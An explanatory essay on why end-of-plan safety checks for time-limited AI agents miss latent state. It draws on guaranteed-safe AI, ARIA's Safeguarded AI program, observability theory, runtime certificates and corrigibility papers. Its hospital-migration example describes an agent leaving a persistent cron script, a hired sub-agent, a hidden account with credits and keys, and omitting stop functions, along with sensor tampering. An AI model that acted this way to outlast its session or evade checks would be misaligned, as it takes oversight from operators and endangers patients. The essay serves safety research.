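# Hidden State That End-of-Plan Safety Checks on AI Miss

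## Time-limited AI plans and the check at the end

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They begin by arguing that a failed test can prove a system unsafe, but passing every test doesn't show what the system will do under untested conditions. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

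Their approach surrounds the AI with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. Suppose a hospital group gives an AI agent 30 days to move its patient records to a new data center. The world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions change the world, including what happens to a record when the agent copies it, how often a disk fails, and what a supplier charges. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the agent against the specification, and produces a proof or a probability bound that other people can audit.

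A policy π is a rule that picks the agent's next action from what it has seen and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, since the designers may not know enough to settle on one. A specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or bounds that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

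So the guarantee is relative to m and ψ. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification for the hospital move leaves out the old supplier, the model can leave the supplier out too, and the proof will still succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues do recognize that designers often replace a hard concept such as harm with something easier to measure, and that such stand-ins tend to fail once a system optimizes for them. A specification may therefore need to be very accurate if the system plans well.

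### Why the guarantee has an end date

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a system that runs indefinitely, but they also describe a more cautious arrangement in which people deploy the system for a finite period and verify it again before it may continue. If that verification fails, operations shut down or switch to a safe mode. The safe mode is included because shutting down can itself be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car.

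A time-limited plan's horizon is the moment it ends. Its terminal condition is whatever must be true at that moment for the plan to count as safe or finished.

A short horizon makes verification easier, since the proof has fewer steps to cover. It also makes the result more trustworthy, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then it is right at any given step with probability at least 1 − ε, and right through all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Whenever the model is right throughout, the proof carries over to the real world. A plan that provably meets an n-step specification inside the model therefore meets it in reality with probability at least

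(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of no violation is 0.97 over 30 steps and 0.37 over 1,000. Keeping it above 0.95 limits the plan to 51 steps. The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model does not always lead to a violation. However, the proof does not supply ε, so people have to estimate it.

Splitting one long deployment into many short ones does not raise the lower bound. Thirty-three runs of 30 steps make 990 steps, and the bound is back at 0.37. Any improvement has to come from the pauses, when people can compare the world with the model, correct what was wrong and decide whether to go on, so what they look at during a pause matters a lot. If they decide to stop, the bound covers only the n steps of the plan, not anything that happens afterward.

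### A timer in the score

The time limit goes back to David Dalrymple's earlier plans for using very powerful AI safely. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, is one of the paper's two lead authors. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he has since marked as largely outdated, he wrote that designers can put a time bound on reinforcement learning (training by reward) so that even high-performing agents avoid "lock-in", roughly an arrangement that people cannot later undo. He had in mind a long bound for the top-level system, possibly decades. In later comments, he described top-level agents with limits on the order of days and human operators who decide whether to redeploy each one. Those agents would pass most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits. The top-level model would decide whether to redeploy the narrower agents, so most of the pauses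 would not involve a person.

Davidad calls the mechanism a shutdown timer. It is part of the score that training uses to select a policy, and nothing that happens after the timer expires affects that score. He argues that a policy selected this way gains nothing by persuading its operators to extend the timer, unless training has gone wrong and produced a system with aims other than the score. He relies on formal verification to rule out that case. He also hopes for a policy that puts real weight on "gracefully shutting itself down on time".

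Scoring an AI only on what happens before a time limit is a good answer to the worry that it will cling to power, but it does much less to prevent harm from what the AI leaves behind. Damage after the limit doesn't affect the score, so a plan that causes serious damage the following week can score as well as one that causes none.

An agent can stop acting while its influence on the world continues. A time bound on reward only limits what the agent has reason to pursue, and a contract that the agent signs on day 12 stays in force however the designers wrote the reward. One commenter's sketch of davidad's plan, written for another reader with the caveat that it was probably wrong, does not make this distinction. It said that after a short period the agent "will not have any effect anymore on the world", provided that time-bounded training works. The people in charge could then judge the results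 and train another agent if they disliked them.

### From A at the start to B at the end

The plan became a funded research program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and make sure that system operates only within agreed limits. Powerful AI would search for proofs, and a checker simple enough for people to verify would confirm them.

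The claims that Dalrymple wants proofs of typically have one shape. If a condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that a condition B holds at time t₁ lies in a stated range:

P( B at t₁ | A at t₀ ) ∈ [l, u]

The claim must hold for every setting of the unknown parameters that the model allows. For the hospital move, A might be that the old data center holds a complete set of records on day 0. B would be the terminal condition on day 30, and the range might run from 0.99 to 1. With a correct certificate, the hospital group knows how likely B is on day 30 but nothing else about that day.

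The thesis allows specifications that cover whole trajectories rather than end states alone. Dalrymple gives an example that caps, at one in 10,000, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have escaped harm if it had done nothing. He also describes a runtime safeguard that checks every step instead of only the end. Before each action, a verifier confirms that a backup controller could very likely still return the system to a safe region afterwards. If the confirmation fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Someone still has to define which states count as safe, though, and if the state description omits the old supplier, the checks will miss it on day 12 as well as on day 30.

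### What became of the program

The 2024 thesis divided the work into three areas: mathematical languages and tools, machine learning to build AI systems that could use them, and applications such as balancing a power grid. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the main phase of the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought many of the capabilities the program needed would arrive soon without its help.

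A revised thesis followed in May 2026 under a new program director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reported that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools, and she judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Applications now start with cybersecurity, and the program ends in late 2027. According to the program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program has £59 million in funding, and £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor.

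Much of the mathematics remains. Ammann still wants specifications that bound the probability of harm relative to a world where the AI did nothing, and she lists energy and transport among later targets. But the part of the program that would have trained AI systems to work under a gatekeeper is gone, so the original workflow is still largely a proposal. The question about end checks also comes up outside ARIA, whenever people give an AI agent a job, a deadline and a test for whether the job is finished.

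### Searching for a plan that passes

A gap in a test matters more when a capable system is searching for ways to pass it. Edge instantiation is the tendency of strong optimization to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme, unintended way. Bill Hibbard once suggested that AIs could learn from pictures to make people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be an enormous number of microscopic smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiles but not their size, so the best solution makes each one as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that when an optimizer maximizes some features of a solution, the features that nobody constrained tend to go to extreme values.

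Simple patches tend not to help. In another of these thought experiments, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent obeys the limit but builds other agents, which flood the workplace.

Yudkowsky calls this second pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", and the fullest account is the article *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. The article describes a search that ranks some option X highest. The designers add a penalty P that they think excludes everything bad about X, and the search then tends to return X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. The article's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. Once the designers penalize giving people heroin, the AI turns to cocaine. Later it plans to have an outside system administer the drug,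 then to pay humans to administer it, then to run an advertising campaign.

Arbital lists three preconditions. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which a close substitute passes the same test. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes, which rules out tic-tac-toe. And the designers must lack an exact description of what they want, which rules out a modern chess program, since the rules of chess define a win completely. An agent that plans a data migration by searching over options involving suppliers, contracts, software and staff meets all three.

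A commenter on the same page objected that nobody sensible will build a system that maximizes a goal minus a list of bad cases, because such a design looks doomed. That may well be right about AI designs. But an end check that gains a line each time somebody notices a new problem looks just as doomed, and people often write checks that way.

### Day 30 at the hospital group

The terminal condition for the hospital move requires that all records are readable, the agent's process has exited, spending is at most £200,000, and no alarm is open. On day 30, the move meets all four requirements. The verifier made no mistake, and the world model predicted all four outcomes correctly.

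Five things remain:

- A script runs every night with write access to the records. The agent set it up to carry late changes across from the old site. The operating system starts it, so it is not part of the agent's process.
- A support agent, a second AI that the first one hired on an outside service, answers questions from hospital staff. It runs on another company's machines.
- A hosting contract binds the hospital group for 36 months. Only payments up to day 30 count as spending, and most of the bills fall due later.
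- An account that appears on none of the hospital group's lists holds prepaid computing credits and access keys. The credits came out of the £200,000.
- The old supplier, having lost the work, has dismissed the staff who ran the old system. The agent owns nothing here and runs nothing, but the hospital group can no longer easily go back.

Each of these is a leftover, something the plan created or changed that persists after the horizon. None requires bad intent. A careful human contractor might have left the same script in place for the same reason, and it might run for years without harming anything. But the hospital group cannot learn from its check whether a leftover is harmless. The check reads four quantities, called its observables. The leftovers are part of the latent state, which is everything else about the world on day 30 that affects what happens later. The split between observables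 and latent state can be defined exactly in mathematical terms.

The numerical guarantee does not cover them either. If one day counts as one step and ε is 0.001, the guarantee for the move holds with probability at least 0.97. The hosting contract runs for about 1,100 days, so even if somebody had written a specification for that whole period and proved that the plan met it, the guaranteed minimum probability would be 0.33.

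## What an end check can and cannot distinguish

Let s = (o, h) be the complete state of the world at the horizon. The observables, o, are the four readings the terminal condition uses in the case of the hospital move. The latent state, h, includes the nightly script and the hosting contract.

The problem needs three more definitions.

- The reachable set R contains every state that the agent's permitted plans can bring about by the horizon.
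- The safe set G contains the states from which no serious harm follows if people carry on as usual.
- A check c takes o and returns "pass" or "reject". It is sound if every state in R that passes also lies in G.

Control theorists often define safety more generously, counting a state as safe if some course of action from there would avoid failure. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to guardrails for AI agents. It suits an agent that is still running and can correct its course. On day 29 the hospital's agent can still delete the nightly script. By day 31 the agent has exited, and nobody can use a remedy that only the agent knew about. For the end of a plan, the definition has to depend on what people will actually do.

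### Two endings with the same readings

Suppose the hospital move can end in two ways. In one, the nightly script switches itself off after it copies the last late change. In the other, it keeps running, and when the old site's disks start to fail months later, it copies damaged records over good ones. The four readings on day 30 are the same in both cases. Call the safe ending (o, h) and the unsafe one (o, h′).

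No check on o alone can classify both endings correctly, because any such check c returns the same answer for both. If c passes them, it has passed an unsafe state and is not sound. If c rejects them, it has rejected a safe ending. A cleverer rule or a more powerful verifier makes no difference as long as o stays the same.

The proof also shows the best that a sound check can do. Let c* pass a set of readings exactly when every reachable state with those readings is safe. This check is sound, and no sound check can pass readings that c* rejects, because that would let through at least one unsafe state. At the hospital, c* rejects even perfect readings because one reachable ending with those readings contains the harmful script, so a sound check on these four readings would never let the move finish.

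The hospital group can make c* less strict by adding a reading that differs between the two endings, such as a list of scheduled tasks. It can also shrink R, for example by taking away the agent's permission to schedule tasks. A more capable agent can reach more states, which makes R larger, so the same check may be sound for a weak agent and unsound for a strong one.

Engineers already use the cautious rule in other settings. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) studies a system that steers airplanes along taxiways by camera. The perception software returns a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the designers choose, and the system may take an action only if it is acceptable at every position in the set. When no action qualifies, Scarbro and colleagues expect the system to abort or return to manual control.

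A supervisor that sees only some of a system's events cannot follow a rule that requires different decisions in situations it cannot tell apart. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to work by Lin and Wonham in 1988. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) contain a small example. An observer can see whether p or r holds at each moment, but not e. A run in which p holds three times looks the same to this observer whether or not e also holds at the second moment. So a trajectory condition, which covers the whole plan, does not solve the problem if nobody observes e.

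### When the readings give a clue

Often the readings are a little more likely in one ending than in the other. Wan and colleagues proved a version of the result for this case. Let α be the probability that the check passes the unsafe ending and β the probability that it rejects the safe one. Let δ measure how well the readings separate the two endings. It is the total variation distance, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two endings give to any event in the readings. Then

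α + β + δ ≥ 1

The check passes the safe ending with probability 1 − β. Passing depends on the readings, so its probability can differ between the two endings by at most δ. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the result. Wan and colleagues considered a gate that approves an agent's actions one at a time, but the same proof works for a check at the end.

Suppose the hospital group adds an audit that finds the harmful script 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Then δ is 0.6. If the group accepts every safe ending, β is 0, and the harmful ending passes at least 40% of the time. Five independent audits would lower that minimum to about 1%. But if the script sits on a machine that the auditors cannot reach, δ is 0 and more audits don't help.

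Wan and colleagues allow that a partly observed system can be safe. Designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, which shrinks R. Operators can also choose an action that is acceptable whether or not the system is in that state. For example, the hospital group could revoke every access key the agent ever held, which disables the script if there is one and does little harm if there isn't. If neither option is available, operators can switch to a backup that has separately been shown to be safe.

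### Three ways a variable drops out

A harmful variable can be missing from a check for different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

An unmeasured variable is one that no sensor reads. For example, the hospital's support agent runs on another company's machines, which the hospital group cannot access. The agent's state is therefore unmeasured, although the world model may represent it accurately.

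An unmodeled variable does not appear in the world model. If the designers never thought about the old supplier's staff, nothing in the model changes when the supplier dismisses them.

An unmentioned variable is in the model, and people may even measure it, but the terminal condition leaves it out. The hosting contract could easily be an example. A model that predicts payments month by month includes all the future bills, but the condition adds up only the payments made by day 30.

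Dalrymple and colleagues have a reply to part of this. They allow a specification to use predicates (statements that are true or false of the world) about things nobody observes, including counterfactual ones, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome if asked. Their specification applies to the world model, which keeps states of the world separate from observations, so such a guarantee is not limited to o.

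This answer works well for unmeasured variables. The terminal condition can require that no agent the plan hired is still running, and the verifier can try to prove this from the model without access to the other company's machines. The answer helps less with unmentioned variables, because although the specification language can express a limit on bills after day 30, somebody has to think of writing it.

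The wise judges' verdict has the same limit, because the verifier evaluates it inside the model, and no predicate can refer to a variable that the model lacks. Real judges would care about the bills whether or not anybody listed them, but the modeled judges can consider only what the model contains. If the model leaves out the supplier's staff, the modeled judges will approve a move that real judges might not.

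Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that is detailed enough for the specification and the setting, but not necessarily complete, and that errs on the side of caution where possible. Such a model can allow a person to do anything within a wide range, without predicting what they will do. That covers uncertainty about a supplier who is already in the model. The researchers also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the model looks wrong. Monitoring can reveal an omitted variable, but only if that variable disturbs something that people measure.

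*The Moonrise Problem* opens with an example from Brian Cantwell Smith. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland signaled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. A proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, because engineers who forgot the moon when they wrote the program would also have forgotten it in the specification. The essay then sketches a possible solution. A future machine-learning system would learn to predict many kinds of raw data, and mathematicians would try to prove that some variable inside it matches the human concept of a nuclear attack. Nobody would need to list moonrises in advance. But this assumes that the system predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, and the human concept may stop fitting the world.

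### Two variables and one sensor

Control theorists have precise terms for hidden variables, and a small example is enough to explain them. At each step, a system multiplies x1 by 0.5 and x2 by 1.2, and then adds an input u to both:

x1(k+1) = 0.5·x1(k) + u(k)

x2(k+1) = 1.2·x2(k) + u(k)

A sensor measures x1, but nothing measures x2. For example, x1 could be the disruption that hospital staff notice during the move, and x2 could be the number of records, in thousands, that a faulty script has damaged. Both start at zero, and the only input is one unit at step 0. The last column shows the result if the factor for x2 is 0.8 instead.

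| Step | x1 (a sensor reads it) | x2 with factor 1.2 | x2 with factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 5.2 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.000000002 | 198 | 0.0015 |

Suppose the terminal condition is that x1 is below 0.01 at step 10, and serious harm occurs if x2 passes 100 by step 30. With the factor 1.2, the plan passes the check at step 10 and the harm occurs at step 27.

The input leaves x1 at 0.002 at step 10, not exactly zero, but an input of only 0.002 at step 9 produces the same reading. In that second case, x2 is also 0.002 at step 10 and reaches only about 0.07 by step 30. The two endings have the same o but only one is safe, so no threshold on x1 separates them.

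A course on MIT OpenCourseWare defines a starting state as unobservable if, for every input, it leads to the same output as a start from zero. A system with such a state is also called unobservable. In the example, starting with x1 = 0 and x2 = 5 gives exactly the same readings as starting with both at zero. Taha (2017) notes in *Observability and State Estimator Design of Dynamical LTI Systems* that in a system with n variables, readings beyond the first n add no information about the starting state. The example has two variables, so readings of x1 after the second add nothing, and no number of them gives any information about the starting value of x2.

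Safety does not require observability, since a hidden variable that dies out may do no harm. Taha calls a system detectable if every mode that does not affect the output is stable. A mode is a pattern that the system multiplies by a fixed factor at each step, and it is stable if the factor's magnitude is less than 1. The example is not detectable with a factor of 1.2, but it is detectable with a factor of 0.8, though still not observable. The same check on x1 is then harmless, because x2 falls to 0.13 by step 10 and keeps shrinking.

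An observer is a procedure that estimates the full state from the inputs and outputs. Peet's *Observability* proves that an observer exists exactly when the system is detectable. The proof for undetectable systems uses a system much like this one. An unmeasured variable grows without limit while the output stays at zero, so an observer that starts at zero keeps estimating zero forever.

Detectability only describes what happens eventually, though. If the factor is 0.8 and a plan adds 1,000 units at step 8 and removes 500 at step 9, then at step 10 x1 is exactly 0 but x2 is 300, and x2 stays above 100 until step 14. So the check is harmless for a single unit of input but not for every input a planner might choose.

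The hospital group does not need to know the whole state either, only whether harm will follow. This fits the definition of functional observability in *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026), under which a quantity qualifies if state changes that cannot show up in the output never alter it. The example fails this test when harm depends on x2. If harm depended only on x1, checking x1 would be enough, however large x2 became. Likewise, nobody has to check a counter that goes up every night if nobody uses it, even though it is also latent state.

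### Working out x2 from the action log

The verifier may have more to go on than sensor readings. If it has a log of the inputs and the right model, it can calculate x2 without measuring it. Applying the rule for x2 repeatedly gives

x2(n) = 1.2ⁿ·x2(0) + 1.2ⁿ⁻¹·u(0) + 1.2ⁿ⁻²·u(1) + … + u(n−1)

The log records one unit of input at step 0 and none afterward. If x2 started at zero, x2(10) = 1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2 and x2(30) = 1.2²⁹ ≈ 198, so the verifier can predict the harm at step 10 and reject the plan. In course notes on the same topic, Kia similarly splits the hidden part of a system into an unknown term from the starting state and a known term from the inputs.

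This is why the result about identical readings applies only to checks on o alone. Once o includes the log, a check can distinguish the plan that added one unit at step 0 from the plan that added 0.002 at step 9. At the hospital, the log shows that the agent created a nightly script with write access. A verifier that understands the operating system's scheduler can tell that the script will run on day 31, even if nobody looks for it on day 30.

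The method fails when the starting state is uncertain or the model is wrong. With a factor of 1.2, an error of 0.01 in x2 at step 0 grows to 2.4 by step 30, whereas with a factor of 0.8 it would almost vanish. If the true factor is 1.25 rather than 1.2, x2 reaches about 646 at step 30, more than three times the forecast.

The log may also be incomplete, which is probably the most serious problem for AI agents. The hospital's log records that the agent hired a support agent, but not what the support agent then did. Control theorists face the same difficulty in systems with several controllers. Wan and colleagues cite a result by Barrett and Lafortune that a single controller's observations and actions are enough to work out every history that is still possible, without knowing its policy. This generally fails with several controllers, because what one of them can infer depends on what the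 others would do in situations it never sees.

### A certificate that assumes stopping is safe

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) describes a safety guarantee that depends on which variables engineers choose to track. A filter sits between a language model and its software tools. It tracks a few yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the agent holds write permission, instead of the full transcript of the model's work. The method uses logs of past runs to compute an upper bound on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within T steps. The bound holds for any language model behind the filter, at a confidence level that the engineers set.

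If an action never appears in the logs for a given state, Baheri and Wei's filter treats it as highly uncertain and blocks it if it could lead to harm. They tested the filter in a simulated file system with a limit of ten tool calls per run. The logs contained no examples of the hazards. Seven controllers, six of them built on language models, completed 1,050 runs behind the filter without one unsafe outcome. Without the filter, the worst of them ended unsafe in 84.7% of runs. A simpler method certified zero risk because it treated its estimates from the same logs as exact, and an adversarial controller then caused harm every time.

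This is good protection against the harms that the predicates can express, while the run lasts. The calculation also needs an assumption about what happens when the agent stops. One of the agent's actions is HALT, which hands control to a person. From any state s that is not already unsafe, HALT leads with certainty to a special state ⊥:

P( ⊥ | s, HALT ) = 1

Baheri and Wei assume that the stopped state ⊥ is safe and that the system never leaves it. The calculated risk after HALT is therefore zero, whatever the agent has set up beforehand. They say this and a companion assumption mean only that "harm cannot be undone and stopping is always possible," but that description omits the permanent safety of the stopped state.

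Several leftovers from the hospital move break this assumption. The nightly script and the support agent keep acting after the agent halts. The contract keeps producing bills even though it runs no process, and anyone who finds the access keys can use the account they belong to. Because the old supplier has lost staff, it would be harder to recover if something else went wrong. A person who takes over after HALT could deal with some of these if they knew about them, but the equation holds whether or not they know.

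Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. HALT then triggers the task, although the certificate treats HALT as the one action that is always safe. Lu adds that delegated work, scheduled actions and saved instructions can outlast the agent that created them.

Even an ordinary stop command can fail to stop what is already running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three trials of interrupting a 30-second command in a harness, the software that runs an AI agent's tools. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists tool calls in progress and delegated access tokens among the things to clean up when an agent ends. For calls that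 cannot be canceled, it proposes recording compensating actions.

The simulated file system shows two of the ways a variable can drop out. One predicate records whether the agent holds write permission. If the agent halts while still holding that permission, the abstract state contains the fact, but the move to ⊥ discards it, so the leftover is unmentioned. The agent may also write to a production file once it has confirmation, and no predicate describes the file's contents. If the file were a script that a scheduler runs every night, the leftover would be unmodeled.

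Baheri and Wei test whether their predicates capture enough by checking whether earlier states help predict the next one. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases with enough data. They say that the test can refute a set of predicates but "never certify one." The test can also miss leftovers because the logs end when the run ends, so a script that first does something the following night leaves no evidence in them.

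The method could handle some of these cases if engineers added a predicate for an active scheduled task and counted any state where it holds as unsafe. But unsafe states are permanent in Baheri and Wei's model, so an agent that created a temporary script and deleted it a minute later would still count as having caused harm. The filter would therefore have to block nearly all such scripts, including useful ones.

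It is hard to enforce a rule that lets the agent create the script on condition that it cleans up afterward. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes gates that approve or block each action before it happens. Such a gate can check only the predicates its designers supply, and it can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate cannot take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm. A rule that the agent eventually deletes every script it creates has the same form, so the gate can block the agent from creating a script but cannot make the agent delete one.

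### False readings and late harm

Leftovers are a different problem from sensor tampering, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the hospital's agent alters the program that tests the records so that it reports damaged records as readable. The reading is then false, and the check would have worked with a true reading. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger, including AI systems that seize control of the mechanism that rewards them, and describe hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Such hardware would not help with the leftovers on day 30, because all four readings are true. The two problems can also occur together, for example if a plan leaves behind a script that will corrupt the next plan's readings.

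Harm that merely arrives late is a different problem. Suppose the agent pays for the move from the account that covers salaries, and the account balance is one of the observables. On day 30 the balance is positive, so the check passes, but on day 40 the hospital group cannot pay its staff. The balance on day 30 was enough to reveal the problem if the check had required a higher minimum. A check on day 40 would also have caught it.

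Neither changing the threshold nor checking later reliably catches a leftover. In the two-variable example with the factor 1.2, no threshold on x1 separates the safe ending from the unsafe one at step 10. Moving the check to step 30 makes the problem worse, because by then x1 is two billionths and x2 is 198.

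## Five kinds of harmful leftover

Five things remained after the hospital move: a nightly script, a hired support agent, a hosting contract, an account holding credits and keys, and a supplier that had dismissed staff. Each is an example of a different kind of leftover, and they persist for different reasons. The script is an instruction stored on a computer. The contract is a promise that a court will enforce, and it would bind the hospital group even if somebody switched off every computer involved. The supplier cut its staff because of what its managers expect to earn. An inspector who can find one kind can easily miss the others.

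### Running processes

A process is a running program. It can start other processes, called its children, which often outlive it. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems, ending a process does not directly end its children, though a hang-up signal ends them in some circumstances, according to the manual page *_Exit(3p)*. On Linux, an orphaned child keeps running and passes to init, the first process the computer starts, or to another process set up to adopt orphans, according to Linux man-pages' *_exit.2* (2025).

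So the agent's process can exit while its children are still running. Suppose the hospital group adopts a stricter reading, that no process the agent ever started is still running. The nightly script passes that too, because it isn't running at noon on day 30. At that point it is only scheduled, by a line in a crontab, a text file of instructions meaning "run this command at this time on this date", in the words of *crontab(5)*. According to Debian's manual, a permanently running program called cron checks every stored crontab once a minute and starts whatever is due. At 2 a.m. cron will start the script without needing the agent.

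Cron runs each command under the account that owns the crontab. If the agent worked through the hospital group's migration account, the script will run under the group's name, with that account's permission to change records. Cron also mails any output to the owner, so error messages go unseen if nobody reads that mailbox.

The harm usually comes from an instruction that stays fixed while circumstances change. Suppose the script compares the two sites every night and, wherever they differ, replaces the new site's version with the old site's. On day 30 this is correct, because some staff still make entries at the old site. On day 45 a doctor corrects a patient's allergy at the new site, and that night the script puts the old entry back. Every record is still readable, so the measurement that the terminal condition uses would look normal even then.

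A pending instruction can also be outside the group's machines. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people stop dangerous systems, that a clean stop must close instructions already sent as well as scheduled tasks. Suppose the hospital's agent emailed the old supplier on day 29 and asked it to wipe its disks on day 40. The supplier's staff will do so, and the hospital group has no scheduled task of its own to cancel.

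Removing a process at the horizon isn't always right, though. If one clinic keeps using the old system until day 44 and the agent deletes the script on day 30, the new site misses two weeks of that clinic's entries. Perez describes a similar problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can release the heat and pressure that operators want to contain, so the law requires trained people to shut the plant down in a set order. The hospital's script is part of the job until day 44 and a hazard from day 45. The state on day 30 belongs to the safe set if somebody will remove the script when the clinic moves, or if the script has an expiry date.

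### Created agents

A script repeats the same steps, whereas an agent chooses its steps to reach a goal. If the hospital group changes a password, the script fails, but the support agent may ask the help desk for the new one. "The AI has shut down" can be true of the agent that did the move while the support agent keeps working, with whatever goal and permissions it received.

Researchers noticed early that a shutdown command does little if it stops only one of several agents. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as switching it off. The paper requires the system to preserve its creators' ability to intervene even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself, so it may create new agents only if they are also corrigible.

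They then show how a plausible design breaks this requirement. The designers give an agent one score, U_N, for its normal work and another, U_S, for shutting down properly if somebody presses a button. An agent that expects to score better in one case than the other has a reason to prevent the button press or to cause it. To remove that reason, the designers add a compensation term to the shutdown score. If a is what the agent does before anyone decides about the button, the compensation is

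f(a) = E[ U_N | not pressed ; a ] − E[ U_S | pressed ; a ]

where E stands for the expected value. The agent now expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button.

Suppose this agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include a stop function at a small cost in time. The example is from Soares and colleagues, with numbers added here for illustration:

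| Software for the machinery | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because doing so scores 100 instead of 99, whether or not somebody presses the button. A larger shutdown penalty would not change this, because the compensation grows by the same amount. When somebody presses the button, the agent shuts itself down as intended, but the machinery keeps moving.

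Soares and colleagues did not find a design that meets all their requirements. They also doubted that an agent should put passing on its shutdown behavior above everything else, since it might then use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

*Corrigibility* leaves open what counts as a shutdown once an agent has begun to change the physical world. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping immediately might endanger people near the machinery. Taking down everything it has built would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

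*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) goes further with a simulated car factory. The agent makes petrol cars until somebody presses a button, after which it should make electric ones. It can also build a second production line, controlled by a sub-agent that either obeys or ignores a stop signal. Both types of sub-agent cost the same, and an agent with a compensation term like the one above has no preference between them. The paper adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any state from which the shutdown goal can no longer be achieved to a minimum degree. With this penalty, the agent builds the line whose sub-agent obeys the stop signal.

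However, the shutdown score counts only finished petrol cars. A sub-agent that makes only petrol engines finishes no cars, so it triggers no penalty, and the main agent has no reason to give it a stop function. The problem of an unmentioned variable therefore recurs with sub-agents. The paper considers a penalty for any unstoppable sub-agent, but this would need definitions of "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" with few loopholes. It instead assumes that advanced agents will want to keep control of their sub-agents anyway, because their own plans may change. That seems reasonable for an agent that expects to keep working. But an agent that stops on day 30 has no plans for day 31, so the argument gives it no reason to care whether anybody can stop its sub-agents after that.

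*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) handles inheritance more directly. In its mathematical model, the hidden state of the world includes the list of all active sub-agents, and the action that creates a sub-agent copies the parent's safety values into it. This is a good solution for sub-agents that the parent builds itself, but it helps less with the hospital's support agent, which the first agent hired but another company built.

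Nayebi also requires every sub-agent to stay corrigible in all future rounds, and proves that no algorithm can decide this for every possible agent and environment. The proof uses an agent that stays idle unless a given computer program finishes, and then does something catastrophic. Always predicting this agent's behavior would require predicting whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The question becomes tractable over a fixed number of steps, so a practical check covers a limited period even though the rule applies indefinitely. Within the model, choosing OFF also moves the whole game to a permanent shutdown state, much as HALT does in Baheri and Wei's certificate, so no sub-agent can act afterwards.

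Some later work drops inheritance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) studies agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances and do not try to prevent such requests. It leaves the preservation of safety measures out of scope. This sensibly narrows a hard problem, but an agent could meet both conditions and still leave other agents running.

Even if the support agent perfectly inherited corrigibility, that would not be enough for a time-limited plan. A corrigible agent stops when somebody asks it to. The first agent finishes and exits on day 30 without being asked, and if the hospital group has never heard of the support agent, nobody will ask it to stop on day 31. Created agents can also defeat limits on how much their creator may change the world.

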